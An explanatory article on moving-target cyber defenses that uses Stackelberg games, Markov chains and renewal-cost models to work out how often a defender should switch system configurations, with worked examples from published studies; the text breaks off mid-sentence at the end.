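# How often to switch configurations in a moving-target defense: Markov game models of timing and cost

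## What a moving-target defense is and how it is modeled

A moving-target defense is a computer-security method in which the defender repeatedly changes a system's configuration, so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. The configuration may be the operating system, the network addresses, the programming language or any other part that the defender can replace while the service keeps running. Each change takes engineering work, requires extra machines or causes downtime. Researchers in security and game theory have therefore built mathematical models to work out how often the defender should switch and what to switch to.

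A moving-target defense counters an advantage that attackers have over any system that stays the same. An attack begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker probes the system to learn what software it runs and where it is weak. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense*, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2017) write that an attacker can explore a fixed web service "at his/her own leisure". Their example is a web service whose program is written in both Python and PHP and whose data are stored in both MySQL and PostgreSQL, two common databases. Either language can work with either database, so the service has four configurations.

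Suppose an attacker spends a week building a MySQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into ordinary user input. If the service always runs on MySQL, the attack works from the day it is ready until someone fixes the flaw. If the service has moved to PostgreSQL by then, the attack fails. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, describe this as the hope that, by the time an attacker has studied the system and built an exploit, the system will have changed enough to make the exploit fail. This depends on the attacker needing time and on the switch replacing the part the attack relies on. Moving from Python to PHP while keeping MySQL, for example, would not stop the injection.

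### Configurations, timing and movement

*A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) describes every moving-target defense by three items: a set of configurations *C*, a timing function *T* that determines when the system switches, and a movement function *M* that determines how it picks the next configuration.

For the web service, *C* has at most four members, and fewer if some language and database do not work together. A larger set makes it harder for an attacker to prepare for every configuration. But Ballot (2022) points out in *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* that a large set is not enough if the attacker can predict which configuration comes next.

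The timing function is the least studied of the three. Most published defenses switch after a constant period, and many of the papers never discuss how long it should be. One experiment in the survey varied the period, rotating the operating system of networked machines every 60 to 300 seconds. At 60 seconds, the rotation often defeated scans with the mapping tool Nmap. Even when a scan identified the operating system correctly, the result was of little use if the system changed before the attack ran. At 300 seconds, the defense seemed weaker against automated attack tools but still worked well against human experts, so the right period depended on the attacker's speed. Other defenses vary the period. Some switch in response to an event, such as an alarm or a rise in the estimated chance of a compromise, and others compute each interval from a model of the attacker.

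The movement function takes the history of past configurations and returns the next one. It has to be random, because an attacker who watches a fixed rotation for long enough can predict the next configuration and prepare for it. Ballot finds that the most common movement function in the literature is the uniform random policy, which picks every configuration with equal probability, but notes that it is not necessarily the best. For the web service, each configuration has a probability of one quarter, so one draw in four leaves the system unchanged.

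A model of switching frequency takes the set of configurations *C* as given and solves for the timing *T*. It usually has to include the movement function *M* as well, because the best time to leave a configuration depends on which one the system is likely to switch to. Replacing the database may cost far more than replacing the language, and one configuration may resist attack for longer than another.

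### Randomizing and committing

Game theory applies because the attacker reacts to whatever rule the defender adopts. In *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Vadlamudi, Sengupta and colleagues (2016) assign illustrative payoffs to attacks on the four configurations. If the language stays fixed at Python and the attacker can use only the two database injections, these payoffs reduce to a two-by-two table. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

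| | MySQL injection | PostgreSQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| Service runs MySQL | −2, 6 | 5, −8 |
| Service runs PostgreSQL | 5, −8 | −2, 6 |

A failed attack earns the defender 5 because it reveals information about the attacker. Running MySQL all the time is a *pure strategy*, a single fixed choice. An attacker who knows this uses the MySQL injection, and the defender gets −2. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each choice. If the defender tosses a fair coin before each interval to choose the database, either injection fails half the time. The defender then averages (−2 + 5)/2 = 1.5, and the attacker averages (6 − 8)/2 = −1.

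An attacker who expects −1 would rather not attack. Vadlamudi and colleagues include that option in the game, with a payoff of 0 for both sides. The fair coin then gives the defender 0, which is better than −2 but not the best the defender can do.

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. The defender is the leader because the defense is in place before the attack. The follower observes the probabilities but not the outcome of each draw, a distinction Conitzer (2016) stresses in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. Randomizing protects the service only while the attacker doesn't know which database is running. An attacker who could see this and strike before the next switch would always choose the matching injection and hold the defender to −2, whatever probabilities the defender chose.

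Let $p$ be the probability that the service runs MySQL. The MySQL injection is then worth $6p - 8(1-p) = 14p - 8$ to the attacker and $-2p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 7p$ to the defender. At $p = 4/7$ the attacker's payoff is zero, so the attacker is indifferent between injecting and staying away. A *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* is the leader's best commitment when the follower responds optimally and breaks ties in the leader's favor. Here the attacker breaks the tie by injecting, and the defender gets 1. Vadlamudi and colleagues report the same values for a population made up only of database attackers: 1.00 for the best mix and 0 for the uniform one.

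The defender benefits from committing to a mix before the attacker chooses. If both sides chose at the same moment, the standard prediction would be a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, and the defender would get 0. A defender who favored MySQL to invite the injection would want to run PostgreSQL if the attacker tried it, and the attacker would anticipate that. More generally, a leader who can commit to a mix never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium. *Stackelberg equilibrium and Security Games* (Kroer, 2022) gives a short proof. The leader can always commit to its Nash strategy, and the follower's best response, with ties broken in the leader's favor, then gives the leader at least its Nash payoff.

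Commitment is usually meant to deter attackers rather than lure them. In Kroer's example, an inspector loses 1 by inspecting an honest party, 6 if the party cheats and is caught, and 10 if the cheating goes undetected. The other party gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 9 if caught. When both move at once, the inspector inspects one time in ten, the other party cheats one time in five, and the inspector averages −2. If the inspector instead commits to the same one-in-ten rate in advance, cheating is no better for the other party than honesty. The other party breaks the tie by staying honest, which raises the inspector's average to −0.1.

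A weakness of both results is that they depend on how the attacker breaks a tie. If the attacker facing $p = 4/7$ stays at home, the defender gets 0 instead of 1. The usual remedy is to move $p$ slightly away from the tie. At $p = 0.58$ the injection is worth 0.12 to the attacker, who strictly prefers it, and the defender still gets 0.94. The defender can always gain a little more by moving $p$ closer to 4/7, so there is no best commitment under the pessimistic rule, where ties go against the leader. This is one reason most researchers use the optimistic rule.

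*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows that the problem is general. When both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the leader's best commitment is, with probability one, either a pure strategy or a mix at which the follower has another, equally good reply that hurts the leader. A moving-target defense has to randomize, so its best commitment will usually be of the second, fragile kind. A defender should stay a safe distance from the computed probabilities, since an attacker who misjudges a margin of 0.12 will not behave as the model predicts.

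These models assume that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs and that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, doubt the second assumption when surveillance is costly or the security measures are hard to see. They think a game of simultaneous moves may fit better in those cases. The assumption is easier to accept for systems under long-term attack. Li, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, argue that a stealthy and persistent attacker will eventually learn the defender's strategy by probing, and they plan for that case.

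The modeled gain over uniform switching can be large. With all four configurations, nine attack options and four kinds of attacker, Vadlamudi and colleagues compute a best mix that assigns probability 0.43 to Python with MySQL, 0.41 to Python with PostgreSQL, 0.16 to PHP with PostgreSQL and 0 to PHP with MySQL. This mix gives the defender a payoff of 0.91, against −0.55 for the uniform random policy. Because the payoffs are illustrative, these figures show that uniform switching can be a poor choice but give little indication of how poor it is on a real site.

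### States, transitions and Markov games

The game above treats each interval independently, but in a real service the cost of the next switch depends on the current configuration. Models therefore add *states*, which record whatever about the present affects the future. In the simplest case, the state is the current configuration. A *transition probability* is the chance of moving from one state to another. When these probabilities depend only on the current state, the sequence of states is a *Markov chain*.

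States let the model capture how the next configuration depends on the current one, which a single mixed strategy leaves out. In the database game, a defender who changes database with probability 0.5 at each interval and one who changes with probability 0.1 both spend half their time on each database over the long run. But an attacker who knows the previous database can guess the next one with 90 percent confidence against the slower defender. The attacker then gains an average of 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 8 = 4.6 from the matching injection, and the defender loses 1.3 on average. The attacker does not attack the faster defender. If each change of database has a cost, which defender does better depends on the size of that cost.

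| Chance of changing database | Defender's payoff from attacks | Net payoff if a change costs 2 | Net payoff if a change costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.1 | −1.3 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The fast defender does best of the three when the switching cost is 2. When the cost is 4, its random switching works no better than never switching, and the slow defender does best.

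A *Markov decision process* is the standard tool for finding the best rule instead of comparing a few by hand. It has a set of states, a set of actions in each state, a cost $c(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in each next state $s'$. A policy names an action for every state. If the defender weights costs one step later by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the lowest achievable total cost from each state, $V(s)$, satisfies

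$$V(s) = \min_a \Big[ c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

If a configuration has a low switching cost to enter but a high one to leave, $c$ is low and $V(s')$ is high in this equation. Some models minimize the average cost per unit of time instead of a discounted sum.

A model can represent time in two ways. The first is to include the time since the last switch in the state, so that $(c, t)$ means the service has been in configuration $c$ for $t$ periods. Staying leads to $(c, t+1)$ and switching leads to $(c', 0)$. Even four configurations with up to 24 hourly steps make 96 states, and Sengupta and colleagues warn in their survey that such models grow too large to solve quickly. The second is to use a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which the defender chooses both the next configuration and the time until the next decision.

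A *Markov game* extends a Markov decision process from one decision-maker to several, whose actions together determine the payoffs and the next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as the stochastic game. The survey maps any moving-target defense to such a game: the states are usually the deployed configurations, the defender's actions are switches, the attacker's actions are exploits, and each side has its own rewards. The full game is hard to solve, so modelers simplify it. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker picks the best attack for the current interval without planning further ahead. The defender's choice then determines the attacker's reply, which reduces the game to a semi-Markov decision process for the defender alone. In their model, attacker types differ in skills and payoffs, and a defender who is unsure which type to expect assigns a probability to each.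 The Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game also assigns probabilities to attacker types, but the probabilities can differ from state to state, and the attacker's actions can influence the next state.

### Switching costs against time for the attacker

How often to switch depends on four quantities. The *switching interval* $\tau$ is the time from one switch to the next. The *attack time* $\xi$ is the random time an attacker needs to break the current configuration. The *loss rate* $L$ is what the defender loses per unit of time while the system is compromised. The *switching cost* $m$ is what the defender incurs for each switch. If every switch makes the attacker start over, the defender's total cost for an interval is $m$ plus $L$ times any time left in the interval after the attack succeeds.

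Shorter intervals incur the switching cost $m$ more often, while longer ones give the attacker more time to get in and stay in. For example, if a switch costs 2 units, a compromise costs 1 unit an hour, and every attack takes exactly three hours, then switching hourly keeps the attacker out at a cost of 2 units an hour. Switching every three hours also keeps the attacker out, but costs only 0.67 an hour. At six hours, the attacker holds the system half the time and the total cost is 0.83 an hour. At 24 hours, it is 0.96. The hourly schedule costs the most, twice as much as leaving the system compromised forever.

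### Origins of the field

The term became established with *Moving Target Defense*, a volume edited by Jajodia, Ghosh and colleagues (2011), which aimed to reverse the attacker's cost advantage and identified virtualization and memory address randomization as the techniques that made this practical. Zhu and Başar (2013), in *Game-Theoretic Approach to Feedback-Driven Multi-stage Moving Target Defense*, modeled the defense as a multistage game in which the defender adjusts to feedback and weighs the cost of each reconfiguration against the reduction in risk. In 2016, Vadlamudi and colleagues introduced the Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and an attacker, who may be one of several types, observes it and responds. Sengupta and colleagues added a matrix of switching costs a year later. Two papers extended these Stackelberg models in 2020. Li and colleagues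 let the defender choose the interval together with the next configuration, while Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*, kept the interval constant and had the defender learn a policy without knowing the payoffs in advance. Sun, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Moving Target Defense Temporal Decision-Making Approach*, still describe timing as underexplored, with most studies focused on which strategy to choose.

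## Checking whether a switch makes the attacker start again

The hourly and three-hourly schedules compared earlier keep the attacker out only if every switch sends the attacker back to the beginning. A defender should check this before working out an interval, because some attacks work as well after a switch as before it. The defender can do this by listing what the attacker needs to know and seeing which items the switch makes useless.

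An attacker who spent a week on a MySQL injection knows the vulnerable input field, the contents of the database tables and MySQL's syntax. Switching to PostgreSQL may change only the syntax. If rewriting the injection takes an hour, the switch sets the attacker back an hour, not a week, and a schedule based on a week's delay will switch far too infrequently.

### A service with a secret key

Evans and colleagues model this check using a service with a vulnerability that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. The defender draws a secret key at random and uses it to transform the service. Ordinary users notice no difference, but an attack written for the original service does no harm. An attacker who learns the key, or enough about it, can adapt the attack to work again. Each key is a configuration, and drawing a new key is a switch.

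In *address-space randomization*, which most modern operating systems include, the key determines where a program's code and data sit in memory. An exploit that has to jump to a particular function fails if the function is somewhere else. In *instruction-set randomization*, the key scrambles the program's machine instructions, and the system unscrambles them just before running them, so code that an attacker injects without knowing the key turns into nonsense.

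An attack on such a service has three phases. During probing, the attacker sends requests that reveal something about the key. During construction, the attacker builds an exploit to fit it. The launch then takes time $t_e$ from the first request to the compromise. An exploit launched at time $t$ succeeds if the key stays the same until $t + t_e$. If the defender draws a new key before then, the exploit no longer fits the key in use. The attacker loses the work that depended on the old key but keeps the tools and the knowledge of the vulnerability.

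The *survival probability* $\rho$ is the chance that a working exploit still works after a switch. If the exploit works with only one key and the switch picks uniformly from $N$ keys, $\rho = 1/N$. If nothing in the exploit depends on the key, $\rho = 1$ and the switch has no effect on it. The survival probability also matters for language models, where an attack may still work after the safeguards change.

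### Attacks that no switch can stop

In a *circumvention attack*, the exploit doesn't rely on anything the key changes. Instruction-set randomization stops injected code, so attackers turned to return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of the program's own code instead. Attackers can also exploit gaps in the randomization. Mac OS X Snow Leopard moved its shared libraries around in memory but left the program's code in place, so an exploit could rely on the parts that didn't move. A database injection works at a higher level than memory, so changing the memory layout doesn't stop it.

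In a *deputy attack*, the attacker gets the program to apply its key to the attacker's own input, which is possible because many programs contain both the key and the code that uses it. Changing the key doesn't stop the attack, because the program then applies the new one. A similar attack overwrites only the last byte of an address stored in memory. The rest of the address is already correct for the current layout, so the altered address points to another function a known distance away.

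Evans and colleagues find that switching does not help against either class, however short the interval. The defender must instead change something the attack depends on.

### Guessing the key

Switching does help against an attacker who simply guesses, but not by much. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely keys, the key stays fixed, and the attacker never repeats a guess. To succeed on exactly try $t$, the attacker has to miss $t-1$ times and then hit:

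$$\Pr[\text{success on try } t] = \frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-t+1}{N-t+2}\cdot\frac{1}{N-t+1} = \frac{1}{N}.$$

The fractions cancel, so the attacker is equally likely to succeed on any try from 1 to $N$, and the average is $(N+1)/2$.

Now suppose the defender draws a new key before every try. Past failures no longer rule anything out, and each try succeeds with probability $1/N$. The average number of tries $A$ satisfies $A = 1 + (1 - 1/N)A$, because the attacker always makes one try and starts again after a miss. This gives $A = N$. Even the fastest switching therefore less than doubles the attacker's work, multiplying it by $2N/(N+1)$.

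Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, derived this result and demonstrated it by attacking the Apache web server on a Linux system that placed the relevant library at one of 65,536 positions. Each probe tried one possible position for a function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed one of the server's worker processes, and Apache replaced it with another that had the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, which revealed the position. With the layout fixed, an attacker needs 32,768 probes on average. Over ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216. A new layout after every crash would have raised the average to 65,536 probes, or about seven minutes at the same speed.

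The defender could get the same doubling without switching by adding one bit to the key. Shacham and colleagues recommend moving to 64-bit machines, which they expect to have at least 40 bits available for randomization instead of 16. At the speed of their attack, guessing 40 bits would take more than a century on average.

A defender who wants the factor of two can get nearly all of it by switching rarely. If the key changes after every $m$ guesses, the attacker needs $N - (m-1)/2$ guesses on average. With 65,536 keys and a switch every 1,000 guesses, that is about 65,037 guesses, more than 99 percent of the average when the key changes after every guess.

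The gain from switching is smaller when more than one guess is right. With $v$ correct settings among $N$, the attacker needs on average $(N+1)/(v+1)$ guesses if the arrangement is fixed and $N/v$ if it changes before every guess. An attacker looking for any of ten vulnerable machines among 256 network addresses therefore needs on average 23.4 probes if the addresses are fixed and 25.6 if they change before every probe. *Analysis of Network Address Shuffling as a Moving Target Defense* (Carroll, Crouse and colleagues, 2014) similarly finds that changing network addresses is an acceptable defense when there are few vulnerable machines in a large address space, but that it burdens legitimate users.

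Attackers can also make one guess cover many keys. A standard method puts a run of do-nothing instructions in front of the attack code, so that a jump to any of them leads to the attack code. A run of 127 such instructions divides the number of keys to search by up to 128. Attackers on web browsers fill much of the memory with copies of the attack code, and a well-built attack of this kind often works on the first attempt, in which case switching does not help.

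### Attacks that need preparation

A switch is more likely to make the attacker start again when the attacker has to gather information from the running system before attacking. The effect depends largely on how long that information has to stay valid.

Sometimes a single probe is enough, such as when an error message reveals a memory address. Software can then build the exploit automatically, so the time from probe to launch is little more than two network round trips. Evans and colleagues conclude that a defender would have to switch within that time, which takes too many resources for most services.

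Later defenses gave the attacker more to do after the leak by shuffling a program's code in small pieces, so that one leaked address reveals only a small part of the layout. The attacker then reads the block of memory around that address, follows its calls and jumps to other blocks, and repeats this until they have enough code fragments for an attack. Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*, timed this search on programs including the Firefox browser and the nginx web server. They treated the shortest time needed to collect a usable set of fragments as the longest safe interval between switches, which ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds. This limit applies only to this search technique, and a faster one would shorten it. But a defender can switch every second far more easily than between two network messages.

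Switching is most effective against *incremental attacks*, in which the attacker learns the key piece by piece. Evans and colleagues give the example of a four-byte key that the attacker can find one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values and takes 128.5 probes on average, so the whole key takes 514. Guessing all four bytes at once would take about two billion.

If the key changes after every $m$ probes, the attacker has to find all four bytes within $m$ probes or begin again. Each way of placing the four successful probes among the $m$ corresponds to exactly one key. For $m$ up to 256, the chance of success in one round is therefore

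$$P(m) = \binom{m}{4} \Big/ 256^4.$$

With a switch every 100 probes, the attacker's chance of success in each round is about 1 in 1,095, so the attack takes roughly 1,095 rounds of 100 probes on average. The table gives the averages for several switching rates. Its last column assumes 150 probes a second, about the speed of the Apache attack.

| Probes between switches | Average probes to find the key | Time at 150 probes a second |
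|---|---|---|
| No switching | 514 | 3.4 seconds |
| 100 | 110,000 | 12 minutes |
| 50 | 930,000 | 1.7 hours |
| 25 | 8.5 million | 16 hours |
| 4 | 17 billion | 3.6 years |

Even the slowest switching rate multiplies this attacker's work by more than 200, whereas switching could at best double a guesser's work. Evans and colleagues nevertheless call switching every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90 percent. At 100 probes per switch and 150 probes a second, that takes 28 minutes. Whether this delay is enough depends on whether defenders would notice and respond to a quarter of a million failed probes in half an hour.

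Faster switching is practical in at least one case. The same authors report that changing an instruction-set key every 100 milliseconds slowed the program by 14 percent on average. An attacker sending 150 probes a second then gets 15 probes per key, and the average attack takes 47 million probes, or 3.6 days. They also suggest changing the key after events such as a crash, since most wrong guesses cause a crash. An attacker may find a probe that does not trigger the event, so the authors favor combining events with a timer.

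Real attacks often mix steps that a switch disrupts with steps that it leaves alone. *MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) emulated a small company network in which a controller changed the routes between machines at fixed intervals, including 10, 20 and 30 seconds. It tested three attacks, each of which went through a public web server and an internal application server to reach a database. With frequent changes, only 4 to 20 percent of the attacks succeeded, and the attacks took 160 to 311 seconds to complete. Shorter intervals consistently did best on a score that weighed security against operating overhead. Even with 30 seconds between changes, a 160-second attack spans at least five changes, so a new route evidently interrupts the attacker without undoing all earlier progress.

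### A host hidden among N addresses

The calculations so far stop when the attacker first succeeds. In practice, the defender keeps switching afterwards, and a later switch may end the attacker's access. *Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense Games* (Maleki, Valizadeh and colleagues, 2016) includes these later switches by modeling the contest as a Markov chain. Its basic example is a vulnerable machine, or host, at one of $N$ network addresses. In each time step, the defender moves the host to a random address with probability $\lambda$, the attacker probes one address with probability $\mu$, or neither does anything.

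The attacker does not see the moves but can go through the addresses in a fixed order, returning to the first address after the last, to avoid repeating any tried since the last move. In state $q$, the attacker has tried $q$ addresses since the last move without success. There are $N$ such states, from 0 to $N-1$, and one more, Win, in which the attacker has found the host and controls it.

| From | To | Probability | Event |
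|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ | 0 | $\lambda$ | The defender moves the host |
| $q$ | $q+1$ | $\mu\,(N-q-1)/(N-q)$ | The attacker probes a wrong address |
| $q$ | Win | $\mu/(N-q)$ | The attacker finds the host |
| $q$ | $q$ | $1-\lambda-\mu$ | Nothing happens |
| Win | 0 | $\lambda$ | The defender moves the host and the attacker loses it |
| Win | Win | $1-\lambda$ | The attacker keeps control |

Over a long time, the chain spends a fixed share $\pi$ of its steps in each state, and it enters each state as often as it leaves it. The chain leaves state 0 when the attacker probes and returns to it from anywhere else when the defender moves the host. Hence $\mu\,\pi(0) = \lambda\,(1-\pi(0))$, and $\pi(0) = \lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$. The same balance at each later state gives

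$$\pi(q) = \left(\frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}\right)^{q} \frac{N-q}{N}\,\pi(0).$$

For the winning state, the balance is $\lambda\,\pi(\text{Win}) = \sum_q \mu\,\pi(q)/(N-q)$. The factors $N-q$ cancel, and adding up the remaining geometric series gives

$$\pi(\text{Win}) = \frac{\mu}{\lambda N}\left[1 - \left(\frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}\right)^{N}\right].$$

This is the share of time the attacker controls the host. For 1,024 addresses and an attacker who probes in half of all steps, the formula gives the last column below. The average time to the first win follows from this share, because each cycle consists of one search and one stay.

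| Defender's rate $\lambda$ | Average steps to first win | Average steps in control | Share of time in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,025 | no end | 100% in the long run |
| 0.001 | 1,352 | 1,000 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 1,948 | 100 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 2,038 | 10 | 0.5% |

Switching at most doubles the time the attacker takes to win for the first time, the same result as for guessing. It helps much more by shortening the attacker's stay. A defender who moves the host in one step out of ten loses it almost as soon as one who moves it in one step out of a hundred, but gets it back in a tenth of the time.

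All of that gain depends on the chain's last move, from Win back to 0. A new address ends the attack if the attacker knows only the old address. It has no effect if the attacker has installed a program on the host that connects back to their own machine, and the attacker's share of time in control then climbs toward 100 percent. A defender who expects the second kind of attacker should restore the host from a clean copy at each switch, or count on no more than the factor of two.

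Maleki and colleagues measure a defense's strength by a single number, its *security capacity*. A defense has a capacity of at least $c$ if the attacker's chance of winning within $2^t$ steps is at most $2^{-s}$ whenever $s + t = c$. They prove that the capacity is at least $-\log_2 \pi(\text{Win})$ if state 0 is the worst starting point for the attacker. If the chain starts in its long-run mix of states, the expected number of steps spent in Win during the first $T$ steps is $T\,\pi(\text{Win})$. The chance of reaching Win during those steps is at most that number, and by assumption an attacker who starts from state 0 does no better.

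For $\lambda = 0.01$ in the example, $\pi(\text{Win})$ is 0.0488 and the capacity is 4.36 bits. With $t = 2$, the attacker's chance of winning within four steps is at most $2^{-2.36}$, or 19.5 percent. Doubling either the number of addresses or the switching rate adds about one bit to the capacity. Maleki and colleagues consider the capacity of this defense rather small in practice, because a network has a limited number of unused addresses.

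They expect the bound to be close to the true chance when $T\,\pi(\text{Win})$ is small, but in this example it is far too high. Each probe hits the host with probability $1/N$, so the chance of a win within $T$ steps is at most $T\mu/N$. For four steps that is 0.2 percent, a hundredth of the bound. The bound is so much higher because an attacker who gets in stays for 100 steps on average, and it includes all of those steps. Capacity therefore better predicts how much of the time an attacker will be inside than how soon the first break-in will come.

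In this chain, the defender learns nothing from the attacker's probes. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (2019) adds a second number to the state that measures how much the defender has learned about the attack. This number rises when a probe hits a decoy machine, and it affects the chance that the defender blocks a later move. In such a model, a long preparation by the attacker can help the defender even between switches.

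### Several targets and several layers

One way to get a larger capacity is to make the attacker find several things at once. Maleki and colleagues consider $K$ targets hidden among $N$ locations, of which the attacker has to know $k$ at the same time. At each switch, the defender moves one target chosen at random. The attacker's long-run share of time in control is then at most

$$\left(\frac{\mu K (K-k+1)}{\lambda (N-k+1)}\right)^{k}.$$

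With the same 1,024 locations and rates of 0.5 and 0.01, the capacity is at least 8.3 bits when the attacker needs all three targets, compared with 4.36 bits for a single host. The capacity grows roughly in proportion to $k$, so the attacker's share of time falls exponentially. While the attacker looks for the third target, the defender may move one of the two already found.

Layered defenses work in a similar way. Maleki and colleagues model a game in which the attacker can work on a layer only while holding the one below it, and the defender keeps switching configurations in every layer. They simulated three identical layers, each with a capacity of 3.32 bits. Breaking a single layer took the attacker 24.3 steps on average, so three would take about 73 steps if the attacker could keep each layer after breaking it. In the simulation, breaking all three took 14,257 steps because the attacker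 kept losing the lower layers while working on the upper ones.

The proven guarantee is much weaker. The proof assumes a defender who stops switching in a layer while the attacker has neither won it nor gained access to it from below. For three layers, it guarantees a capacity of at least 7.97 bits, less than the 9.96-bit sum of their individual capacities. A simulation with this weaker defender took 471.8 steps. Both simulations show a large advantage over a single layer, but the figures come from a toy example with three states per layer.

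Layers multiply the attacker's work only if the attacker cannot attack them separately. Evans and colleagues give the example of combining address-space randomization, which has a 24-bit key, with an instruction-set key that an attacker can find one byte at a time. If a wrong guess at either key crashes the server in the same way, the attacker has to get the address and the first byte right together, and so must search $2^{32}$ combinations, or about 4.3 billion. If the attacker can test the two separately, the search shrinks to $2^{24} + 2^8$, or about 17 million. They suggest staggering the switches so that the keys are never all unchanged for long. However, the instruction-set key adds nothing against return-oriented programming, because the attacker injects no code and needs only the addresses.

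## Setting the time between switches

Once a defender knows that a switch sends the attacker back to the start, they must decide how long to keep each configuration. The simplest model considers only timing, so it assumes that every configuration is equally hard to attack and every switch costs the same. A switch removes an attacker who has already broken in and erases the progress of one who has not. The attacker starts again immediately after each switch, and the defender cannot tell whether an attack has succeeded.

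### The cost per hour

As before, the defender's cost for one interval is $m$ plus $L$ times any time left in the interval after the attack succeeds. The average cost is $m + L\,E(\tau-\xi)^+$, where $(\tau-\xi)^+$ is the larger of $\tau-\xi$ and zero, and $E$ is the average over possible attack times.

Because each switch starts the contest afresh, the intervals form what probability theorists call a renewal-reward process. The long-run cost per hour of such a process is the average cost of one cycle divided by its average length:

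$$C(\tau) = \frac{m + L\,E(\tau-\xi)^+}{\tau}.$$

In *Towards Cost-Effective Moving Target Defense Against DDoS and Covert Channel Attacks*, Wang, Li and Chen (2016) apply this approach to a broad range of attacks, including floods of traffic that overwhelm a service and hidden channels that leak data in the cloud. They choose the switching time that minimizes the long-run cost rate. In simulations based on real network traffic, their algorithm did better than known switching schemes.

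The formula is easier to interpret in terms of the time for which the defender keeps the system clean. In each interval that is $\min(\xi,\tau)$, the attack time or the interval, whichever is shorter. Hence

$$C(\tau) = L - \frac{L\,E[\min(\xi,\tau)] - m}{\tau}.$$

A defender who never switches eventually loses $L$ every hour. Switching improves on this only if the clean time after each switch avoids losses greater than the switching cost $m$. That clean time averages at most the mean attack time $E(\xi)$, so no switching interval is worthwhile once $m$ reaches $L\,E(\xi)$. This limit holds for any distribution of attack times with a finite mean.

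Below the limit, the best interval comes from setting the derivative of $C$ to zero. Lengthening the interval slightly adds loss at the rate $L\,P(\xi \le \tau)$, since the attacker is in control at the end of the interval with probability $P(\xi \le \tau)$. The condition is

$$L\,P(\xi \le \tau) = C(\tau).$$

The defender should therefore keep a configuration until the expected loss per hour has risen to the average hourly cost of the whole schedule.

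### Exponential attack times

Researchers usually assume that attack times follow an exponential distribution with rate $\mu$ and mean $1/\mu$. Jones, Outkin and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD*, justify this by describing an attacker who makes repeated attempts, each with the same chance of success. Such an attacker makes no progress from one attempt to the next, so after 30 hours without success, the expected remaining time is still $1/\mu$.

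The average clean time is then $(1-e^{-\mu\tau})/\mu$. With $x = \mu\tau$, the interval measured in mean attack times, the cost becomes

$$\frac{C}{L} = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-x} - m\mu/L}{x},$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$1 - e^{-x}(1+x) = \frac{m\mu}{L}.$$

The left side rises steadily from 0 toward 1 as $x$ grows, so the equation has exactly one solution if $m$ is less than $L/\mu$ and none otherwise. At the solution, the cost per hour is $L(1-e^{-x})$.

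In an invented example, attacks take 40 hours on average, a compromise costs 1,000 an hour, and a switch costs 4,000. The right side is $4{,}000/(40 \times 1{,}000) = 0.1$, which gives $x = 0.532$ and an interval of 21.3 hours.

| Interval | Switching, per hour | Losses, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 800 | 60 | 860 |
| 10 hours | 400 | 115 | 515 |
| 21.3 hours | 188 | 224 | 412 |
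| 40 hours | 100 | 368 | 468 |
| 80 hours | 50 | 568 | 618 |
| One week | 24 | 765 | 789 |
| Never | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even on the best schedule, the attacker controls the system 22 percent of the time. To cut that share to 6 percent, the defender would have to switch every five hours and spend more on switching than the extra security is worth. Switching more often than every 4.2 hours costs more than never switching.

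Any interval between 15 and 30 hours has a cost within 5 percent of the minimum, so a defender can get most of the benefit without precise estimates. But at 80 hours, about four times the best interval of 21 hours, the cost is 50 percent higher.

The switching cost changes the best interval between switches and limits how much even that interval can save.

| Cost of a switch | Best interval | Cost per hour |
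|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.7 hours | 215 |
| 4,000 | 21.3 hours | 412 |
| 20,000 | 67 hours | 813 |
| 36,000 | 156 hours | 980 |
| 40,000 or more | Never switch | 1,000 |

When switches are cheap, the best interval is roughly $\sqrt{2m/(L\mu)}$, so a switch that costs four times as much should happen about half as often. As the switching cost approaches the limit, the best interval grows without bound, but most of the saving disappears well before then. At a switching cost of 20,000, half the limit, switching reduces the hourly cost by only 19 percent.

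### Attack times that the defender knows

The rule changes if every attack takes exactly $a$ hours and the defender knows it. As in the earlier three-hour example, the cost per hour falls to $m/a$ as the interval grows to $a$. Beyond $a$, the cost is

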